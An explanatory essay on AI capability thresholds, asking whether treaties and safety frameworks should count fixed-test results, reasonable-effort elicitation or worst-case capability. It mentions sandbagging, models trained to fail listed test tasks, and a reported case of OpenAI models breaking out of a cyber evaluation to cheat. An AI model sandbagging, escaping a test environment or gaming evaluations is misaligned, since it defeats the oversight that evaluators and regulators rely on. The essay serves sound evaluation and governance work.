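# AI capability thresholds whose result depends on how hard evaluators try

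## Why a capability score depends on the tester's effort

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a legal or promised consequence when an AI model reaches it. The developer may have to tighten its security, hold back a release or report to a regulator; under some proposals, governments would meet. Most thresholds concern abilities that could help someone do large-scale harm, such as making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or breaking into computer systems. Evaluators test for these abilities by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. The score may be the share of tasks solved, or a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

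A capability score depends on both the model and how it is tested. A model may fail a task when one tester types in a plain question, but solve it with the same weights when another tester supplies software tools and allows twenty tries. So whether a rule tied to a certain score takes effect depends partly on how hard the tester tried.

### Where the thresholds are

AI companies set their own capability thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In each, the developer names in advance the capabilities it would consider intolerable without safeguards. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background create and deploy a CBRN weapon. Some frameworks require particular safeguards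 once a model reaches a threshold. Under others, the developer reassesses the risk with safeguards in place and then decides what to do.

A threshold is incomplete unless it names the user, so the mention of people with a basic background matters more than it may seem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as standing on a ladder with some of the rungs already built. A state laboratory has materials and trained staff, and a novice has neither, so the same model may get the laboratory to the harmful outcome but leave the novice far short of it.

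The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code offers them a way to comply. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept but must do so beforehand, which stops them from changing the limit when a release depends on it.

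No international agreement of this kind is in force. In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text contains no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews more detailed proposals, many of which set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, includes numerical thresholds that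 its drafters call guesses.

The debate over "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do, is mostly about capabilities. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it largely puts the burden on developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits that developers would promise not to cross until they understand and can monitor their models better. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but gave no initial figure. Measuring perplexity requires no clever prompting, which may be part of its appeal, but evaluators would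 need much more than a perplexity figure to conclude whether a model could help someone make weapons.

### How testers raise a score

Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task. The European code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives its purpose as accurately measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as part science and part craft. Methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. The gains can be large, and the institute cites research that equates them with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

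The easiest way to raise a score is to change the prompt, the text the tester gives the model. Asking the model to plan or to split the task into parts raises the score because the model then works through intermediate steps it would otherwise skip.

A tester may give the model tools that let it do more than write text, such as a command line, a programming environment or internet access. The software that connects the model to these tools, and gives it memory and repeated turns, is called the scaffold (or harness). Tools and scaffold together raise the score because the model can run its own code, read the error message and try again, so it can recover from an early mistake. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.

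A tester can also raise the score by collecting several answers and keeping the best. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about two times in three. But someone has to recognise the right answer. That is easy when the task is to break into a server, since the break-in either works or doesn't, and much harder for a novice who has five different laboratory protocols and can't tell which is sound.

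Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on examples that the tester selects. It raises the score by teaching the model the skills and answer format of the task, and it can also remove refusals. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a tester who asks for help with a pathogen and is refused learns very little about the model's knowledge. Signatories of the European code must therefore give their evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

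The last factor is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Testers often count it in tokens, the pieces of text the model reads and writes. A larger budget raises the score because the model can reason for longer and try more approaches before it answers. Developers vary these conditions in their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records cyber evaluations with flexible token limits and CBRN evaluations scored by pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

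All these choices belong in a testing protocol, which sets out in writing a test's tasks, tools, prompts, fine-tuning, budgets, number of attempts and scoring. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without such details is really a claim about one test configuration. They audited academic papers on language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Those papers don't trigger any rules, but if a threshold had the same omission, nobody could tell whether a given model had crossed it. Listing techniques is not enough to fix this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because its framework names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but offers no evidence that this effort would match an attacker's.

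### A rule that applies at 50%

Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. One model solves 35% when evaluators give it a bare prompt. It solves 48% after they add tools and a scaffold, and 61% after they also fine-tune it.

The European code's glossary treats fine-tuned variants as versions of one model. A developer could fairly object that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the evaluators built something it never released. The glossary's approach seems right when users can fine-tune the model themselves, as anyone with the weights can. It is less obviously right when outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's servers.

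The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what a better-equipped or more persistent user could get from the same model. The gap is at least 26 percentage points for the bare-prompt test and at least 13 for the test with tools. Both could be larger, because nobody knows whether 61% is the ceiling. Averaging a thousand more runs with the bare prompt would make the 35% figure very precise but would not reveal the 61%, because the gap is not random error.

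### Success proves more than failure

The three scores carry different weight as evidence. The evaluators watched the model solve the tasks behind the 61% score, so it can do them. The 35% score shows only how far this attempt got under these conditions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a provider's evaluation "a *lower bound*, not an upper bound".

A model can fail a test for many reasons besides inability. It may have refused the task or underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. It may also have met a CAPTCHA or a broken server, which *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists among the reasons benchmarks can understate what a model can do. The same paper distinguishes average from best performance and concludes that testers need large samples only to estimate the average, since one clean success is enough to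 show that something is possible.

A high score has to be valid to count as evidence of a capability. If the answers were in the training data, it shows memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score achieved that way would be invalid, though the break-in itself demonstrated hacking ability, arguably better than the test would have.

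A success also applies only to the task that the evaluators set. Musheno's primer for CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This result shows that the model helped with writing, but when a separate trial put 153 participants in a laboratory, the researchers found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and its result doesn't rule out an effect with later models or better-trained users.

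This is awkward for rule-makers, who usually want a test to show that a model lacks a capability. A company under the European code has to identify a tier that its model has not reached, and a red line of the kind under discussion would require a developer to prove that its model cannot do something. The Frontier Model Forum describes the common ways evaluators argue for such a conclusion. They may compare a new model with an older one that they judged safe, show that it lacks a skill needed to carry out an attack, or have novices act out much of an attack with and without the model's help. These methods are reasonable, but they all assume competent elicitation. For instance, if testers under-elicited the older model, their judgment that it was safe is weak evidence that the new one is safe.

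### What a rule could count

A rule therefore has to specify which capability it means, and there are at least three candidates.

Demonstrated capability is what the model has done in testing. In the example, it would be 35% if the evaluators had stopped after the bare prompt and 48% if they had stopped after the test with tools, and the rule would not apply in either case. Once they have fine-tuned the model and it scores 61%, the rule applies unless its drafters restricted it to one named test. For a given model, demonstrated capability can rise but not fall as testing continues, so anyone who doesn't want the rule to apply has a reason to stop testing early.

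Reasonably elicitable capability is what the model would do if a competent tester made the effort that a stated standard requires, whether or not anyone has made it. Under a standard that requires tools and a scaffold but no fine-tuning, the model scores 48%, two points below the threshold. If the standard also requires fine-tuning, the model scores 61% and crosses it. An evaluator who ran only the bare prompt has not yet tested the model to either standard. The European code sets a standard of this kind, since its signatories must at least match the elicitation of the attackers they have in mind.

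Possible capability is what the model could do for the best-equipped user, whether or not anyone has shown it. In the example it is at least 61%. It might be 65% or 90%, and further tests can only raise the lower bound. In worst-case testing, evaluators try to get as close to this figure as they can, usually by fine-tuning the model and removing its refusals. How far possible capability lies above the reasonable figure depends on who the best-equipped user is. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources. The gap could be wide between rival states, because the user to worry about may be the other government.

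There are five main views on how a rule should account for the tester's effort. It could count only the result of a fixed test, count what a reasonable effort would reveal, or require worst-case testing. It could keep an ordinary test but take effect at a score below the level regarded as dangerous, which leaves a safety margin. Or it could infer capability from training compute by a rebuttable presumption, which treats the model as having the capability until the party concerned proves otherwise. Supporters of these views disagree about how much elicitation changes a score, and about how much computing power and how many attempts a test should allow. They also disagree about what to learn from missile treaties, which had to deal with both tested and achievable range, whether a testing protocol can keep up with the technology, and whether rival states could ever test each other's models hard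 enough.

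## The case for counting only what a model has shown in a fixed test

On this view, the parties to an agreement settle the testing protocol before they have a particular model to judge, and write it into an annex. A model crosses the threshold only by passing that test. The model that scored 48% on the hacking tasks with tools would stay below a 50% line, even if somebody later fine-tuned it and published the 61% score.

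No published treaty proposal seems to fix the elicitation method in an annex. Many of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* let evaluation results decide whether a developer may continue, but the review calls evaluation an immature science. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency pause a training run if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The article defines no test and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex still to be written. This section therefore reconstructs the case for a fixed test from guidelines on test design, European law and arguments about treaties in general.

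### Why a government might want one

A government that signs a treaty wants to know in advance what would breach it, which lawyers call legal certainty. *Article IV* provides little of this, because "worrisome" means whatever the agency decides when it sees the results. With a fixed test in the annex, a developer can see that an unfinished model scores 43% and plan for the day it reaches 50%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds on which experts can easily agree whether a model has exceeded them. It argues that people should disagree while designing the test, because disputes do much more damage once the results are in. This advice is for evaluators, but it seems even more important for rival governments, which know whose model is at stake once they see the results.

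A fixed test also treats the parties equally. Suppose two states have equally capable models but one has much better evaluators. If the rule counts whatever anyone has managed to elicit, the state with the better evaluators crosses the threshold first and is penalized for testing well. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, though over a wide range of budgets instead of one. They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores when the budget is large, so even matched conditions aren't perfectly neutral, because a small budget can hide much of the newer models' advantage.

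Another party can repeat a fixed test and should get nearly the same score from the same model. If it doesn't, the two sides can compare settings until they find the difference. This matters because a national AI safety institute may get the access needed for sensitive tests only from developers in its own country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* concludes that institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results, which is easier if they all follow the same protocol.

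The best argument for a fixed test is probably that it helps a state answer accusations. If a rule counts possible capability, one state can always allege that its rival's model would cross the line with a better scaffold or more attempts. The rival can't disprove this, since a failed test shows only that one attempt failed. If a treaty annex specifies the test, the rival can run it and show the result. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States and Russia have each accused the other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia also suspended its part in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, alleging American non-compliance. That treaty had numerical limits and inspections, so precise rules don't stop governments from accusing each other, even if they make the accusations easier to answer.

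Finke ranks accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real risk, above verifiability, and he observes that the two generally trade off. His ranking applies to conditions for loosening a treaty's limits, but a fixed test involves the same tradeoff.

### What the clause has to fix

A specimen clause, written here for illustration, might read:

> A model crosses the threshold if and only if it solves an average of at least 50 of the 100 tasks in List A over three complete tests. The tester uses the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, does not train it further, and runs it in the software in List B. The model gets five separate attempts at each task. Each attempt allows one submission and up to 10 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. The tester does not tell the model whether an attempt succeeded. A task is solved if the program in List C accepts at least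 one attempt.

Most of these details are there because two honest testers could otherwise get different scores. List A has to name the individual tasks, not just the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their main benchmarks. They warn that most of their scores are not directly comparable with published ones, because of this limit and their larger budgets.

List B has to contain the scaffold itself. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest that tests of longer computer tasks need a command line, a Python tool and a tool for editing code. Two teams could meet that description with quite different software, so the paper suggests that the regulator could supply a ready-made version. The software also determines what happens when the transcript grows too long for the model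 to read at once. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, it replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model once the transcript passed 130,000 tokens.

The budget needs to specify what counts toward it as well as its size. A scaffold typically resends the transcript to the model at every turn, so input can use up much of the budget, and counting only output would let the model do far more. "Attempt" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a fresh start or another submission within the same run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed both. They ran each task five times under each of two conditions and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. Under one of the conditions, they also told the model whether each answer was right.

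Parties to a treaty can agree more easily on a program to score answers than on a judge. McFadyen and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers on two of their benchmarks, and a treaty that did this would also have to specify a fixed grading model. Scoring by program works much better for hacking than for biology, where a program can't easily tell whether a laboratory protocol would work.

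Even with a complete clause, the result depends partly on chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If each of the 100 tasks were an independent coin flip, the number solved would have a standard deviation of five. Averaging three tests would reduce that to about three. A model near the threshold could therefore pass one month and fail the next, and a party that could choose which three tests to report would choose those with the lowest scores. The annex would have to make parties announce their tests beforehand.

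### "Recorded" capabilities in the EU's AI Act

European law already contains something close to this view. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models cover those with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (European Commission, *Article 3*, official text as of May 2026). On a natural reading, "recorded" means that somebody has measured the capability and written it down. The threshold would then exclude anything the leading models might do for a better-equipped user but have never done.

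However, the definition uses "recorded" only for the leading models. For the model under assessment, it refers simply to "capabilities", which could include some that no test has shown. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" but doesn't name any. It also states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, which is a reason not to treat one early test as final. The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities above a certain amount of training compute and lets the Commission designate models by its own decision, so it doesn't rely on tests alone. The wording supports counting demonstrated capability when setting the standard for comparison, but leaves open how to measure a model against that standard.

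The recorded level that serves as the standard also rises as the leading models improve, so a provider can't know today what will count next year. A treaty with a fixed number would give providers better notice.

Hobbhahn and colleagues show what a protocol for the Act could look like. They wrote their study for the Commission's research service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Their worked example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard expert questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The tester asks the model to reason step by step, gives it no worked examples and sets temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 1. One run is enough for MMLU-Pro, and the tester averages three for each of the others. With the four results written as fractions M, G, A and H, in that order,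 the score is

2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98H − 5.25

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method used here to find the combination of scores on which more than 30 existing models differ most. The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99.

A model that scored 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would get a combined score of about 1.37 and cross the threshold. If each result were four percentage points lower, the combined score would be about 0.96 and the model would stay below the threshold. A change in the prompt could easily make a four-point difference, which is why the study specifies the prompting so closely.

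Hobbhahn and colleagues only need to compare models with each other, so they don't try to get the best possible performance from each one. That is a reasonable defence under the AI Act, whose definition is relative. It doesn't work for a treaty on dangerous capabilities, because governments want to know whether a model can break into a power grid, and they can't learn that from its rank among other models.

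### Testing badly, or not at all

If only a passed test counts, a party that never runs the test never crosses the threshold. The treaty could address this by requiring each party to run the test in the annex on every model above a certain size before anyone uses it, and by treating an untested model as having crossed. This would work for models that the parties declare, but like any rule based on testing, it would not reach hidden ones.

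Careless or half-hearted testing is harder to prevent. Hobbhahn and colleagues think providers are unlikely to get away with it on question-and-answer benchmarks, because the instructions are so detailed, but they see more room for it in longer computer tasks. They also expect reputation to help, since customers may think a low score means a poor product. That is plausible for a company, but it doesn't apply to a government laboratory that has a secret model and no customers.

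Their firmer remedy is a second test. If the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider claimed to use, the regulator's score takes precedence. Outside testing also addresses a conflict of interest. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, some developers claim they can test their own models more successfully because they know them best. Under a threshold treaty, that expertise helps little if the developer would prefer a low score. An outside tester who has the annex and the model can catch a botched run, but only if a rival state is willing to hand over the model.

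None of these replies helps if the annex is weak. The governments negotiating it would have their own models, which would give them a reason to agree on a small budget and a clumsy scaffold. Even a test designed in good faith can fall short. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025), who gave well-rewarded testers a fixed time to make an AI system produce harmful content. The testers often succeeded, but in 3,000 hours of combined effort none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When an open challenge let anyone try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The experiment measured safeguards rather than capabilities, but the problem is the same, because the result of a fixed effort was a poor guide to what a larger group could do.

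### Training around the test

Finke lists the lack of an "adversarially robust specification of levels of capability" among the difficulties with capability limits in a treaty. A fixed annex is a specification, but it is not obviously robust against someone trying to get round it. His precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by displacement and gun-barrel diameter. Both are easy to measure, yet several parties broke the treaty, in some cases only in spirit. Missile treaties later faced a related problem, the gap between a missile's tested range and its achievable range.

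A developer who knows the tasks can train the model on them. Gekker and colleagues point out that a hacking test then no longer measures whether the model can find new flaws. Memorised solutions make the score too high, which doesn't help a developer who wants to stay below a threshold. That developer would be more tempted to train the model to fail the listed tasks while keeping the skill for everything else. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to expose violations.

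Secret tasks make this kind of cheating much harder. The annex would describe the type of task and give samples, while a neutral body kept the real set. A developer could no longer train the model to fail only the test tasks, so it would have to suppress the whole skill and lose the use of it, unless the model could detect a test.

But secrecy makes the fixed test less appealing. A state can't rehearse a test it hasn't seen, and if its model crosses the threshold, the state can't check whether the tasks were fair. Hobbhahn and colleagues want every question to be public if providers are to test their own models, but would also let the regulator use hidden sets to detect cheating. A sensible compromise would be to apply the threshold to the public tasks and use the hidden ones as a check. If a model did much better on the hidden set, somebody had probably trained it to fail the public one.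 The parties would still have to agree in advance which score counted.

Outside testers could run both sets, but only under the conditions in the annex. Similarly, under the precedence rule in the European study, the regulator's score prevails only if it came from the provider's stated methods. Suppose an outside tester fine-tunes the model in the hacking example and gets 61%. Under a treaty that counts only the fixed test, governments would have to ignore this result, even though it shows the model can score that high. Many would find that hard to accept, but if they let the result count, the test would no longer be fixed and they would need another way to decide how much effort is enough.

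## The case for counting what a reasonable effort would bring out

Another way to decide how much effort is enough is to ask what a competent tester would have found. Negligence law uses a similar standard. A court decides whether a driver was careless by comparing what the driver did with what a careful person would have done on the same road. A regulator could likewise compare the developer's test with the one a competent team would have run on the same model. If the model would have scored above the threshold on the competent team's test, it has crossed the threshold, whatever the developer reported.

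Counting what a reasonable effort would bring out removes the incentive to stop testing early. A developer who tries only the bare prompt and reports 35% on the hacking tasks gains nothing, because the regulator can reply that any competent tester would have given the model tools, and can order that test. The parties also don't have to amend a treaty whenever a better scaffold appears, since a competent tester would use it. However, nobody can read the result off a single test, because someone has to judge what a competent tester would have done.

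### The standard in the European code

The most developed text of this kind is probably the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the European code that covers the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test with elicitation that is at least state of the art. Their techniques must minimise the risk that evaluators miss something the model can do and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix's examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to inference compute, rate limits, scaffold and tools.

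Besides matching the likely misusers, evaluators must, at a minimum, match the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools. A company that plans to build its model into a coding agent therefore can't test it only in a chat window. The same applies to a company that knows similar models already run inside such agents and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

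The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best at the time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology beyond that. So a company held to the state of the art can't excuse a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way. Courts have applied similar reasoning to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court did not accept the defence that such radios were not yet standard on tugs.

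Appendix 3.4 covers the people, access and time that good elicitation needs. Test teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the field, which members might show by a doctorate, a widely used evaluation method they developed or three years of relevant work. The company must give them the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and the reasoning it writes out before answering. They also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. Finally, they need time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That figure is only an example, but if a company took three days, an inspector could reasonably ask why.

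Signatories may run lighter tests during development, but they must carry out the full assessment at least before they put the model on the market. Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outside evaluators. A signatory is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that counts as a safe reference, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

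### When the state of the art and the likely misuser differ

The two main standards, the state of the art and the likely misuser, can require very different amounts of work. Suppose novices use a chatbot through its public website. They can't fine-tune it, they write poor prompts, and they often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Evaluators could match them in an afternoon. The state of the art is the higher standard in this scenario, because it would still require evaluators to use a version that doesn't refuse and to give it tools.

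But a strong attacker may draw out more of a model's abilities than evaluators do. The security rules in the European Commission's code describe a non-state group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Suppose such a group stole a model and spent three months, at 20 working days a month, drawing out its hacking skills. The group would put in 600 person-days, while five evaluators working for the 20 days in the code's example would put in 100. Even if the evaluators knew every published technique, they might find less, because the attackers could try far more things and might know unpublished techniques.

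On a natural reading, signatories must meet both standards, so the more demanding one applies in each scenario. Criminals who can reach the example model only through the developer's servers might get 48% with good tools. Evaluators working at the state of the art would probably fine-tune it as well and get 61%, which is over the 50% threshold. The developer could fairly complain that the rule counts a score the expected attacker can't reach, though that complaint would be weaker if somebody could steal the weights.

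### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to

OpenAI mainly bases its testing effort on what an attacker could do. In September 2026 it was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), although The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's stated aim is to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Its testers use the most capable system settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds. They adjust their effort to the access users will have. For example, they would fine-tune the model if OpenAI planned to release the weights.

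OpenAI's approach and the European code could give different results on this last point. The code lists fine-tuning among its techniques without tying it to the release of weights. A tester who followed OpenAI's approach might decide that a model on OpenAI's own servers doesn't need the kind of fine-tuning that took the example model to 61%.

OpenAI also treats any one-time result as a lower bound, and it says it will track improvements in scaffolds and techniques and reassess its tests when necessary. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI would either look for a way to overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound. A group of senior staff then weighs the scores with other evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests.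 An outsider can therefore see how hard OpenAI intends to try but can't check from the framework whether it did.

A case in August 2026 put this approach to a serious test. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold. Part of the definition of that threshold is that a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so testing the model with a bare prompt could not have settled the question. Twenty-five days later, after more evidence and additional evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. A rule that counts only demonstrated capability might have classed Astra as below the threshold for those 25 days. A reasonable-effort standard would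 have required OpenAI to keep testing after its first inconclusive result, because a competent tester would have done so. But such a rule would also have to specify how to treat a model while testing continues. OpenAI chose to keep much of its Astra work on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, provides for Risk Reports and their external review. It covers how reviewers are selected, when they come in, what access they get, and what their review contains. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite of the policy partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. External review suits a reasonableness standard well because someone other than the developer can ask why the testers stopped where they did. It is much less useful if the reviewers can read the report but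 can't run the model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. *Frontier safety*, the company's summary of its approach, commits it to protocols that detect when a model reaches a dangerous capability level at any stage of its life, and to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That is a weakness for this view in particular, because a developer that judges whether its own effort was reasonable is in much the same position as a driver who decides whether he drove carefully.

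### How the promises and the practice compare

In December 2025, six researchers, most of them at SaferAI, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a systematic attempt to grade such promises. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and reasons. The researchers also looked for evidence that a developer's elicitation would match an attacker's, and gave one developer half marks on this point.

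Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. These scores cover everything from risk identification to board oversight, so they don't measure elicitation alone. The researchers also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both replaced their frameworks since then. Still, a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that impossible criteria aren't the only reason for the low scores.

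The study found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, and that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Loose wording can also matter under California's SB-53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. The researchers find it unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised only "appropriate" elicitation, a prosecutor would have to prove what was appropriate.

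The Future of Life Institute looked at reported practice instead. It compared what eight developers disclosed about one 2025 model each with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported a range of techniques:

- Anthropic's testers improved their CBRN prompts by studying the model's failures, and used versions without refusals.
- OpenAI's gave the model 12 attempts at hacking challenges. OpenAI also reported custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but did not specify which tests used which.
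- Google DeepMind's allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests. On machine-learning research tasks they compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours of work either way.

The institute's entry for the other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, is "Not Mentioned". They may have done the work without reporting it, and all eight companies may have changed their practice with later models. But if "reasonable" meant whatever most developers report, the comparison would support almost no standard. The three that did report differ so much in the number of attempts and length of runs that a regulator would have no common practice to copy. That is a good reason for the code to aim beyond best practice, and it means somebody has to work out independently what a competent tester does.

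### Checklists and declared assumptions

Other professions define reasonable effort in written standards, which a court can use to judge a surgeon or an auditor. The British AI Security Institute has written a similar checklist of good practice for its own teams' elicitation experiments. Part of it is ordinary scientific method. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and make sure that test answers haven't leaked into the training data. They report both failures and successes in a common format, so that other teams don't repeat the failed approaches.

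The rest concerns getting the model to perform well. Researchers fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. An outsider can easily verify that a team ran a pilot study, but would find it much harder to verify that the team tried every useful prompt, because there is always another to try. The institute treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, and a regulator would probably have to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum lists overlapping practices for the industry, such as checking whether a model scored low because it refused the task, but calls its account a snapshot of a fast-moving field.

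In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that developers spell out the reasoning that a checklist leaves implicit. Developers who conclude that a model is safe because it failed a test are assuming that they have thought of all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the test tasks would also be unable to cause the real harm, and that their testers adequately elicited the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart would have developers publish these assumptions and defend each one before outside experts, withholding an assumption from publication only if revealing it would itself be dangerous.

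In the hacking example, a developer might declare that it did not fine-tune the model because attackers could reach it only through the company's servers. This assumes that nobody will steal the weights, so reviewers could examine the company's security to help judge whether 48% or 61% is the relevant score. Without the declaration, they might never learn that the decision not to fine-tune depended on that security.

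The proposal goes further than the European code, which requires signatories to record why they chose a particular method and to produce that record if the European AI Office asks. Barnett and Thiergart would stop development if the developer could not justify its assumptions, even if every test had come out well. Uncertainty about the tester's effort would then count against the developer, much as doubt would count against the driver in a negligence case if he had to prove that he had been careful.

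Barnett and Thiergart don't think a developer can justify its elicitation equally well for every danger. When the danger is misuse, evaluators can have an advantage because they can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the ordinary one. Evaluators may then be able to show that no likely misuser could do better. When the danger is that a model might cause harm on its own, there is no human misuser to match, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might be underperforming on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify a claim that evaluators have done this. Their argument seems right, and it marks a limit of the whole approach, since a reasonable effort is easiest to define when there is another person's effort to compare it with.

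### Hindsight, secrecy and rival standards

Critics of a reasonableness standard can object that developers learn what was reasonable only after someone else does better. For example, a company might test its model in January with the best methods it knows and get 48%. In June an outside team publishes a new scaffold and gets 55%. A reviewer who knows that the scaffold works may easily believe the company should have thought of it.

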